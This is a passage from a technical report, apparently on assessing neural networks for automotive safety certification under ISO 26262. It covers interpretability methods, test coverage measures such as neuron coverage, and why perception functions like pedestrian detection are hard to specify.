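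Features leave much of the model's computation unexplained. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement model without corrections chose the same next word as the original for only half of the prompts, though the prompts excluded easy cases. In a representative graph with corrections, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced through features to the words of the prompt. The other 39 per cent started at corrections, which have no interpretation. The graphs explained less for unusual inputs, where a safety assessor most needs an explanation. When somebody asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the graph could not show why because almost every node for the scrambled words was a correction.

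Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from one word to another. Circuit tracing follows this information, but its graphs also leave out why a head moved it. When the model was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for the letter of the correct option but did not show how the model determined which option was correct.

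### Parameter decomposition

Features describe a network's activity, but a programmer would expect to find units in the code, and the nearest equivalent to code is the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that researchers should look in the weights, where training stores a model's mechanisms, because methods based on activity do not yet give a standard way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms.

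*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has taken this furthest. It writes each table of weights as a sum of many simple tables, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A training program adjusts the simple tables towards three goals. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter for any one input, and switching off any combination of the others must leave the output unchanged. Switching off all the others together would be too weak a test, because two tables with opposite effects could cancel out and look unnecessary when both matter.

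When applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 parts in total and about 205 for each word or piece of a word. Many had readable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to "and", "or" and "but". Giving the method between half and four times as many parts to work with hardly changed the number it used, whereas the networks used in circuit tracing use almost any number of features they are given. The parts mostly did not follow the network's designed structure. Those that control attention typically spread over several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have put the boundaries in the wrong places.

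With only the necessary parts switched on, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, which leaves a great deal unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for harmful combinations among the supposedly unnecessary parts. On a scale where 0 means unchanged predictions, a search of 20 steps found combinations that scored 0.8, and one of 320 steps found combinations that scored 40. They argue that complete resistance to such searches may be the wrong goal, since an adversary can add up tiny random effects that never matter in practice. They have not settled how much resistance is enough. This matters because explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the whole model only if the parts left out make no difference.

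Repeating the decomposition with new random numbers gave only partly similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part to the most similar one in the other run and averaged the similarities, where 1 means identical. The average was about 0.5 for the patterns that the parts respond to and add, compared with 0.13 before training. For the networks used in circuit tracing, trained in the usual way, the average was 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a maker could choose one and keep it, as programmers choose one of many ways to divide up a program, but would have to show that it is accurate. They leave vision models to future work.

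### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead of analysing an ordinary network afterwards. They trained small models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

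One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit still did the task when Gao and colleagues froze everything else at its average value, and performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing a part alone.

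Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They tested this on the full model, and it failed as predicted. A reviewer who objects to the 8 in `brake_decision` also finds a fault by reading how the code works.

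Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that separately trained networks arrived at a similar method. This is modest evidence against the claim that structure changes arbitrarily from one training run to the next, though the networks may still store the method in different parts.

The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, so even a reviewer who understands the circuit may not know everything its components do. Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. That alone probably rules them out for a car that has to analyse camera images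 many times a second.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) measures how much of a weight-sparse model is readable when no task is chosen in advance. The researchers removed one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. The rules held up reliably on new text for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no reliable description.

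No method has yet produced parts with all four properties of a unit:

| Method | Can engineers state the function? | Can testers run it alone? | Is the remainder small? | Do the same parts recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Often | No, only change it in place | No | Less than half, in the largest tests |
| Circuit tracing | Often, with some wrong labels | No, only change it in place | No | Partly |
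| Parameter decomposition | Often | Partly, by switching off other parts | No | Partly |
| Sparse training | Yes, for a few small circuits | Yes, for those circuits | Only within the chosen task | Some indirect evidence |

The last column mostly reflects repeated analyses of one network. Retraining the network is a harder test, and it is the relevant one for a maker who sends out regular updates.

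### Explanations that only sound right

A description of what a part of the network does is useful only if it is true. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe the reasoning a model used, from justifications, which a system learns to produce by modelling how a person might defend the same decision. They accept only introspective explanations as a basis for assurance, because justifications do not reflect the model's internal process.

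Suppose a planner brakes for pedestrians because it has learned to react to their long shadows on sunny mornings. Given the same scene, a language model trained on human explanations outputs "braking for a pedestrian". There is a pedestrian in the scene, but the explanation misstates why the planner braked. An assessor who accepts it will conclude that the planner recognises pedestrians, although the car may not brake for them on an overcast day.

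Several driving systems now produce such text. Gagvani and colleagues mention DriveLM and Alpamayo-R1, which use large models to answer questions about the scene, and Hint-AD, which generates captions aligned with the driving model's internal state. They object that such methods add outputs without identifying the features the planner uses. Hint-AD's captions may be closer to introspection than the other systems' answers, but a manufacturer would have to show that whatever changes the caption also changes the driving.

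Interpretability tools can also produce justifications. In one of the ordinary models Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, 12 per cent of the weights had a rule that fitted the text it was written from. Only 0.4 per cent had a rule that held up reliably on new text, so nearly all of those plausible descriptions were no use as evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in replacement models trained to copy a network's final output. The replacement for each layer had learned to compensate for errors in the layers before it. When they gave it correct inputs instead, the loss in performance was 3 to 20 times greater. The replacement model had been giving good answers by a method the original network did not use. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this risk by training their replacement to match every layer, but acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee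 the same mechanism.

An assessor can tell the two kinds of explanation apart by asking for predictions. An explanation that describes the real process should predict what happens when the network is changed or given an unfamiliar input, as the bracket circuit did for long lists. Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement models this way by making the same change in the replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects were still similar (about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, which matters because the last layer produces the decision.

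## Which certification methods stop working on a neural network?

Until researchers can divide a neural network into readable parts, a maker has to submit the whole network for assessment. Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires evidence from methods developed for code. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki have twice estimated how many of those methods still work on a network, first by sorting them into groups and then by calculating a score.

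### How many methods survive

In 2017, Salay and colleagues listed 75 software techniques from Part 6, of which 34 apply to units. They assumed that only individual units use machine learning and that ordinary code connects them. Some of the 34, such as boundary-value tests, work on a network unchanged because the tester never looks inside the unit. Others, such as walk-throughs, need adapting because a programmer cannot lead colleagues through weights step by step as they would through code. The rest do not apply. For example, a network has no variable names, so the rule against using the same name for two purposes is irrelevant.

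About 40 per cent of the techniques fell into the last group, and the share barely changed when Salay and colleagues counted only those the standard recommends. Most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged belong to the lower ASILs, so the result is less encouraging for braking or steering.

The 2018 list has 83 entries. The eight extra ones are probably the coding guidelines, such as naming conventions, which the first count seems to have left out. This time Salay and Czarnecki calculated one score for verification, which covers reviews and analyses, and one for testing. For a given ASIL, *a*, the score is:

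S(a) = sum of C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ sum of R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of one kind. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL, 1 if it recommends it, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the method still works under the given condition and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of recommended methods that still work, with highly recommended ones counting double.

The appendix gives ratings for four methods of handling errors, which are enough to show the arithmetic:

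| Method | R at ASIL A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a failed calculation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graceful degradation, which gives up less important functions first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting codes for data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose some condition ruled out only redundancy. The score would be 3 ÷ 3 = 1 at ASIL A and B, 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 at C and 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 at D. The average of 0.87 would be too optimistic for a maker working at ASIL D.

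Salay and Czarnecki also report averages over the four ASILs, but theirs hide very little, because the standard deviation is never above 0.03:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification available, model not readable | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| No specification, model readable | 0.50 | 0.52 |

An unreadable network with a complete specification loses three quarters of verification but almost no testing. A pedestrian detector is unreadable and also lacks a complete specification, so it is worse off than either row suggests. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but any method that fails in either row must also fail here, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing can still apply.

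### How far to trust the scores

The weights of 1 and 2 are arbitrary, but they probably matter little, because the scores hardly change from one ASIL to the next even though the ratings do. The result depends much more on the yes-or-no verdicts, which are the judgement of two researchers.

Some verdicts could easily have been different. Salay and Czarnecki argue that formal verification and static analysis (automatic examination of code without running it) are also less effective when a model is unreadable, because engineers have to understand the implementation to interpret the results. Yet their report mentions a tool that automatically checks properties of networks, and counting such tools as working would raise the score above 0.26. One verdict changed between the two studies. In a back-to-back test, engineers run a design model and the finished code on the same inputs and compare the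 outputs. The 2017 study classed this method as adaptable to machine learning, but the 2018 report classed it as inapplicable.

Another weakness of the 40 per cent figure is that it counts every technique equally, whatever its effect on safety. Ten of the 34 techniques are design rules for source code, such as avoiding global variables and recursion. If the 2017 count treated all ten as inapplicable, they account for 29 of the 40 percentage points. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that such rules also make it hard to accept programs in mature functional and logic languages. So much of the 40 per cent comes from rules suited to one style of programming, which a maker could drop with little loss of safety. Losing code review is more serious, though it accounts for only two or three of the techniques listed.

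Neither study measured how many faults each method catches, so a score of 0.26 does not mean reviewers would find a quarter of the faults.

Both used the 2011 edition of the standard. The 2018 edition extended its scope from passenger cars to lorries, buses and motorcycles. For software units, it merged the verification and testing methods into one table and added pair programming, in which two people write code together. It has no rules for trained models, so recounting with the 2018 edition would change the figures slightly but would not solve the problem.

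Work on IEC 61508 provides some independent support. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 research papers and mapped their methods to the standard's software lifecycle. They concluded that its main testing and verification activities still make sense for neural networks, but most need new techniques. They found no strong connection between the techniques researchers had proposed and the standards. For instance, none of the papers focused on precisely defining a test configuration, which an assessor needs to repeat a test.

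### Going through the methods

The report by Salay and Czarnecki discusses each verification and testing method for units. In short:

| Method | Does it work on a network? |
|---|---|
| Walk-through and inspection | Only if people can read the network |
| Semi-formal verification | Yes, for example by searching for inputs that give wrong outputs |
| Formal verification | For properties that engineers can specify |
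| Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Not directly, though something similar may be possible |
| Static code analysis | In the form of automatic property checks |
| Semantic code analysis | Possibly, after translating the network into another form |
| Requirements-based test | As far as the requirements go |
| Interface and resource-usage tests | Yes |
| Fault injection | Yes, by altering weights |
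| Back-to-back comparison | No |

Walk-throughs and inspections are a particular loss because they can make up for a poor specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector without any specification, since everybody knows what a pedestrian is. But reviewers can't read a neural network's logic this way, so they can't use these methods where they would help most.

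The coding rules are meant to make code simpler and easier to understand, but they don't do this for a neural network. A typical network has no pointers, recursion or unconditional jumps, so its maker could mark several of the rules as fulfilled even though the network is no easier to understand as a result.

Control-flow analysis examines the possible paths through a program. In `brake_decision`, an analyst would check that each of the three paths sets `decision` before the function returns it. A typical network puts every picture through the same layers in the same order, whether or not it shows a pedestrian, so the analysis is easy but reveals almost nothing. It is more useful for some other trained models, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and so has different paths that an analyst can follow.

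Fault injection still works on a neural network. Testers break connections or change weights at random and observe the output. Forcing neuron h1 in network A to zero, which made the network miss both kinds of disagreement between the channels, was a small example. The method shows how damage, such as that from a corrupted memory chip, affects a network, but not whether the undamaged network learned the right thing.

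Boundary-value tests also apply to a neural network in principle, but testers need to know where the boundary is. For `brake_decision` at 20 metres per second, it is at 35 metres. Nobody can list the pictures that fall just inside or just outside the category "pedestrian". A related method, equivalence partitioning, divides the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, so testers need to try only a few from each group. Henriksson and colleagues list it among the requirements whose meaning for a network is unclear.

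*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. With "How" misspelled as "Htow", the model still gave the right answer, "not equivalent", but with "medicine" misspelled as "medicwne", it switched to "equivalent". A sensible tester would have put both misspellings in the same group and might have tried only the first.

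Henriksson and colleagues asked their two experts about the methods that matter most at ASIL D, the highest risk level. The standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 unit-level methods at that level, and seven of those need adapting according to the 2017 study. The experts answered in writing and then in separate interviews. They suggested inspecting the training tools and the architecture design, and they wanted semi-formal methods applied to the training phase as well. They thought existing tools covered static code analysis, branch coverage and MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage).

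Existing tools can measure branch coverage on the program that runs the network, but this is less helpful than it sounds because that program was never in doubt.

### When failed tests are normal

Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 50 of 10,000 test pictures wrong. As Salay and Czarnecki read the unit-testing rules, each of those failures is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment, even though the developers expected some errors and may be pleased with the result.

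If `brake_decision` fails a test, a programmer corrects the faulty line and reruns the tests. The detector's developers have no such line to correct, but they can add the 50 pictures to the training set and retrain the network. They can then no longer use those pictures to test how the network handles unfamiliar ones, and the retraining may introduce errors in answers that were right.

Treating a neural network like hardware, for which the standard tolerates a very low failure rate, does not quite work. A spare device helps against random hardware faults because they seldom strike two devices at the same moment. An identical copy of a network with fixed weights usually doesn't help, because both normally fail on the same picture every time.

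The failure rate is an estimate. With 50 errors in 10,000 pictures, the true rate is between about 0.36 and 0.64 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, provided the pictures are a fair sample of what the car will meet. They may well not be, since dangerous situations are rare and easily under-represented. Salay and colleagues add that even an exact rate would be a long-run average, and that a real car could do worse because it meets a finite number of situations.

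A neural network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. A detector might find the pedestrian in a test picture because it has learned to react to zebra crossings, and then miss people who cross elsewhere. Salay and Czarnecki class this as unintended functionality and want developers to check the reasons behind test results, which they concede takes some interpretability. This weakens their own score of 0.97 for testing an unreadable network, because the score measures whether testers can carry out a method, not how much they can conclude from it.

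### Evidence that retraining cancels

After developers retrain a network, the test pictures, their correct answers and the reviews of the program that runs the network remain valid. But the fault injection results no longer apply, because they were obtained with the old weights.

Old test results also can't be safely reused for a retrained network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built a tool that alters a test input step by step, for instance by changing the lighting in a picture, until networks trained for the same task disagree about it. They used it to compare a small network for recognising handwritten digits, trained on 60,000 images, with slightly different versions of itself. When the training sets differed by one image in size, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It found one after an average of 616 steps when they differed by 100 images, and after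 257 when they differed by 10,000.

A tiny update may leave a network's behaviour almost unchanged, but a difference of 100 images in 60,000 was enough to make the old and new versions give different outputs for some inputs. The number of steps indicates how hard such inputs are to find, but not how often a car would encounter one. Without knowing that, a careful maker would have to rerun the whole test set after every update.

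### Structural coverage

Besides branch coverage and MC/DC, ISO 26262 lists a simpler measure for units, statement coverage, which is the share of statements that run at least once. If a coverage figure is too low, developers must add tests or justify the shortfall.

For a neural network, code coverage is high from the start. Pei and colleagues took 15 networks for tasks such as recognising objects, steering a car and detecting malware, and found that ten random inputs ran 100 per cent of the lines of code in each. Every input goes through the same loops, so line coverage is the same after ten tests as after ten million.

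Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a variant of statement coverage. On the same ten inputs, neuron coverage was at most 34 per cent, and between 2.5 and 3.9 per cent for the three steering networks, so unlike code coverage it still had room to increase.

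The two-channel networks show what the measure can miss. Both should output 1 when the channels disagree. A neuron counts as covered if its output is above zero in some test, and the output neuron is excluded. In network A, a single test with both channels on gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, which is full coverage, but the tester has not tried any disagreement between the channels. The same test covers no neurons in network B, where each neuron detects one kind of disagreement, so full coverage takes one test for each kind.

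Neuron coverage is thus a good guide for network B, whose neurons match the parts of the requirement, but a poor one for network A. Pei and colleagues justified the measure with research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so large networks look more like network A.

Researchers have since proposed many refinements. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists them year by year, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several of the main ones. These are typical:

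| Measure | What the tests should achieve |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron's output above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of *k* slices of the range that the neuron's output had in training |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push the output above and below that range |
| Sign-sign coverage, modelled on MC/DC | Show that a sign change in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer |

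Most of these measures require the tester to choose a setting that heavily affects the result. For the language model BERT, Ren and colleagues measured neuron coverage of 100 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and 83 per cent with a threshold of 0.75, using the same 5,000 tests. Statement coverage needs no threshold because a line of code either runs or does not.

It is also hard to write a test for an uncovered neuron. If no test has triggered the FAULT branch in `brake_decision`, a tester can read the condition and supply a negative distance, but nobody can tell by looking at an uncovered neuron which kind of street scene is missing from the tests.

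### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Pei and colleagues had some evidence that coverage helps. When they made it one of DeepXplore's goals, the tool altered its starting pictures by 7 to 30 per cent more, which made the tests more varied. It also found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements between networks, but they did not see this as a drawback, since many disagreements can have the same cause and a few varied ones may be more useful.

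In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) tested that idea by counting causes instead of errors. They grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group. The networks then correctly classified 67 and 69 per cent of the group's remaining images, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other groups, so the images in a group probably share a cause.

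They then drew random sets of test images and checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more faults. For neuron coverage, they found a significant positive correlation in 2 of 30 combinations of network, dataset and set size. Across all seven coverage measures, they found one in 18 of 210. A measure of image variety correlated moderately with faults in all 30 combinations, and it requires no access to the inside of the network. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do better to collect varied images than to try to activate inactive neurons.

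Other experiments on image networks had similar results. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) measured sign-sign coverage on 200 test sets with different shares of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Sets with larger shares tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that higher neuron coverage was associated with slightly lower scores on one measure of robustness and had no significant association with another. *D-Score* (2023) summarises earlier evaluations in which higher neuron coverage led to test inputs that were less natural and detected fewer defects.

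Most of these networks were small by current standards, but Ren and colleagues obtained a similar result for language models. They started with 5,000 inputs that each model classified correctly, then added inputs with misspellings that were either harmless or caused errors. Coverage increased in both cases. The inputs that caused errors increased it by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new. Coverage measured variety well, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations on one test and 30 of 33 on another. Using coverage to guide the generation of inputs that fool the model increased their number by 3.35 or 4.56 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

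Coverage may still lead testers to some faults that stronger methods miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed that tools guided by coverage are less effective than tools that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input increase the error fastest. However, retraining with the gradient-based tools did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tools had found.

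Newer coverage measures also have problems. NLC, from 2023, measures how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together. Adding tests can never reduce the coverage of a conventional program, but in one of Ren and colleagues' experiments it lowered NLC from 0.188 to 0.154. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot know when they have finished. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that it does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

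Salay and Czarnecki were more hopeful about such measures, writing in 2018, a year after DeepXplore, that neuron coverage and the network version of MC/DC could serve the same purpose as the standard's metrics. Experiments since then give an assessor little reason to accept high neuron coverage as a sign that testing is complete. The experts whom Henriksson and colleagues interviewed considered it irrelevant whether a network has full branch coverage. They said testers should instead check its sensitivity, since a slight change in the input should not cause a large change in the output. The model that mishandled "medicwne" would have failed that test regardless of its coverage.

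## Is the missing unit the main obstacle, or the missing specification?

Some safety researchers regard the missing specification as a more basic obstacle than the missing unit. Even if interpretability research let a reviewer read a pedestrian detector as easily as `brake_decision`, the reviewer would still need a specification to compare it with. `brake_decision` has a complete specification, but nobody has written one for recognising pedestrians, and these researchers think that nobody can.

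The view that the missing specification is the main obstacle is largely right for perception, the task of working out from sensor data what is around the car. For functions that engineers can specify completely, automatic tools can do some of the work of a human reader. But specifications contain mistakes and gaps, and people find these more easily when they can read the unit.

### Functions that resist specification

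In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts maker Bosch described the problem in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. Anti-lock brakes and stability control rely on physical models of the car that are complete enough to yield a full specification. A system that reacts to traffic also has to interpret what its sensors detect and predict what other people will do.

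Their main example is an emergency brake with a radar sensor, which may brake only when a collision is unavoidable. Physics alone can establish this only a few hundred milliseconds before impact, too late to be much use. For the system to brake earlier, engineers have to add assumptions, for instance about reaction times and tyre condition, and some of these will occasionally be wrong. They also have to define a vehicle in terms of radar reflections, so the system may mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car.

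Spanfelner and colleagues call a model oversimplified if it covers every input but ignores something relevant. Airbag designers, for instance, define an accident as a certain acceleration. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole caused that acceleration and set off an airbag, which led to an accident. As far as anyone could tell, the software had done what its specification required. The 8 in `brake_decision` is the same kind of mistake, because it ignores wet roads.

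A model is underspecified if engineers have only samples of the right answers, such as thousands of hours of labelled driving video. Engineers can analyse an oversimplified model before they build anything, but an underspecified model gets the rest of its answers only during development, when somebody generalises from the samples. That generalisation may be wrong. For example, a straight line can fit a few points on a sine wave well but be useless everywhere else.

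This leaves a gap in the V-model. The safety goal is about cars and collisions, but the software requirements describe a general-purpose learning method, and only the samples connect the two. Reviews and unit tests can show that each neuron calculates correctly, but not that the system meets its safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues propose closing the gap with statistics. Engineers would estimate how often the system violates its safety goal and compare this with an accepted rate, much as they already do for hardware failures under the standard.

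All of this applies even if the radar brake contains no neural network. Salay and colleagues extended the argument to machine learning with the example of recognising a pedestrian, which they suggest may be "inherently unspecifiable". "Pedestrian" is a human category, and they cite evidence that people need examples as well as rules to define such categories. If so, some functions may require machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) makes the same point and adds that testers cannot fully verify perception if nobody can fully specify it.

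Some perception tasks can be specified, though. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a system that must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre in the distance ahead. This requirement is clear, and a tester could check it on a track with a tape measure. According to the paper, the difficulty is that current perception systems cannot meet it with "probability 1".

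Nobody can write down the rule that maps the network's input to the right answer. The input is an array of pixel values, and an enormous variety of arrays show a pedestrian. Sometimes the array does not determine the answer, because a person and a life-size poster of that person can produce the same picture. So engineers can state fairly completely what the system must do on the street and still lack a complete specification for the software unit, which receives only pixels.

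### Why a training set does not fill the gap

A training set gives the right answers only for its own examples. Salay and Czarnecki contrast this with a specification, which is valuable for safety because it applies to a potentially infinite set of inputs. The line `if distance < stopping`, for example, covers every possible distance. Training also doesn't count as verification, since a low final training error shows only that the network fits the examples. The network may have learned incidental details of the place where the pictures were taken, and the streets may change after the car is sold.

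Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, provide an experiment on this point. They trained several networks to suggest manoeuvres on a motorway, using 84 inputs such as the car's speed and the positions of the nearest vehicles. One safety requirement was that a network must never suggest moving left at high speed when another vehicle is on the left. They first confirmed that the training data contained no such risky behaviour, and then calculated the highest leftward speed each network could suggest in that situation:

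| Network | Highest leftward speed with a vehicle on the left | Time to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 neurons | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | No maximum found, but proved to be at most 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

At 2.11 metres per second, a car would cross a 3.5-metre-wide lane in under two seconds. All the networks were trained on the same clean data, but some did not satisfy the requirement. The researchers could discover this only because they had written the requirement separately from the data.

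### Partial specifications

The requirement that Cheng and colleagues checked only forbids the car from doing one thing. It is a partial specification, a condition that every correct output must meet but that does not determine the output for every input. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can for each ML component, and they define several forms.

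The most general form has a precondition, *pre*, and a postcondition, *post*. A component F, which turns an input I into an output F(I), meets the specification if:

for every I: if I satisfies *pre*, then the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

In the motorway example, *pre* is "there is a vehicle on the left" and *post* is "the suggested leftward speed is below the limit". A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial one allows one or more.

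For a component that answers yes or no, engineers can also write sufficient and necessary conditions:

- Sufficient: if I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes
- Necessary: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C

According to Salay and Czarnecki, an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. They also give a necessary condition, that the object is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but most dogs and litter bins meet it too. Objects that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one can be classified only by the trained model.

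Both conditions hold only "with high likelyhood", as Salay and Czarnecki put it. A shop-window mannequin meets the sufficient condition, and a performer on stilts fails the necessary one, which was a height limit of 9 feet in the 2017 paper. A rule that is only probably true can help to catch errors, but a proof that a network obeys the height limit would also prove that the network ignores the performer on stilts.

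An invariant is a change to the input that must not change the output. For a change *g*, such as adding snow to the picture:

for every I: F(g(I)) = F(I)

In an equivariant, the output has to change in a way that matches the change in the input, so that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). For example, if a program reduces the resolution of pictures, rotating the input by 90 degrees must rotate the output by 90 degrees. These rules are useful because developers can apply them to inputs whose correct output they do not know.

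Invariants are also easy to get wrong. Under one invariant in the report by Salay and Czarnecki, moving the content of a picture one pixel to the right must not change the detector's answer. Repeating this shift eventually moves the pedestrian out of the picture. If each new column on the left is blank, every picture ends up blank, so a detector that obeyed the rule exactly would have to give the same answer for all pictures. The rule needs a precondition, such as that no pedestrian is touching the right edge, but this precondition uses the word "pedestrian", which the specification was supposed to help define.

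A specification can also describe the task and the performance it requires. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes listing what the system must perceive about a pedestrian, such as pose, movement and activity, along with conditions that affect detection, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. It also proposes setting a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. Developers can use such a specification to decide which pictures to collect, and testers can use it to decide what to measure, but it still doesn't define which pixel arrays show a pedestrian.

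### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki translate their sufficient condition into formal logic. Slightly simplified, an object is a pedestrian if it has parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that:

Leg(l) and Leg(l′) and Torso(t) and Arm(a) and Arm(a′) and Head(h) and Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) and l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′

The formula is precise enough for a careful reader to find two omissions. It does not require the head to be connected to anything, and it drops the condition that the object is standing. Much of the value of a written specification is that readers can find such mistakes.

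But a program cannot apply the formula to a picture without a definition of a leg, and a leg is no easier to define in pixels than a pedestrian. Defining it by a thigh, a knee and a foot adds three more terms that need definitions. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a similar problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

One proposal is to use a specification language closer to the sensor data, such as a Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as connected parts that can shift relative to each other. A person can see what the model describes, and a program can test whether it fits a picture. However, developers still train it partly on examples.

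Another approach is to use a second network in place of the missing definition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test problem in which one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance and another estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the given distance, so the requirement is about the vehicle's distance rather than pixels. The proof covers only images that the generating network can produce, so an assessor would need evidence that these resemble what a real camera records.

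The motorway networks avoid the grounding problem because their inputs are already speeds and positions. Another component in the car has to produce those numbers, and if that component is a camera network, it has the grounding problem instead.

### Four combinations

A component can lack a complete specification, lack a readable implementation, or lack both:

| | People can read it | People cannot read it |
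|---|---|---|
| **Completely specified** | `brake_decision` | The ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table of aircraft manoeuvres |
| **Not completely specified** | A Deformable Part Model that detects pedestrians | A neural network that detects pedestrians |

By Salay and Czarnecki's count, an unreadable component with a complete specification loses most verification methods but hardly any testing methods. The ACAS Xu networks are a practical example, because researchers have studied them for years and can compare them with an exact answer.

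### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It takes seven inputs, including the distance to the intruder, both speeds and the previous advice, and chooses one of five outputs: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. A program calculated the best choice in advance for a grid of situations and stored the results in tables. There are five tables, one for each previous advice, and each covers nearly 90 million situations (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). In operation, the system looks up the nearest point on the grid, so the tables give one answer for every situation and are therefore a complete specification.

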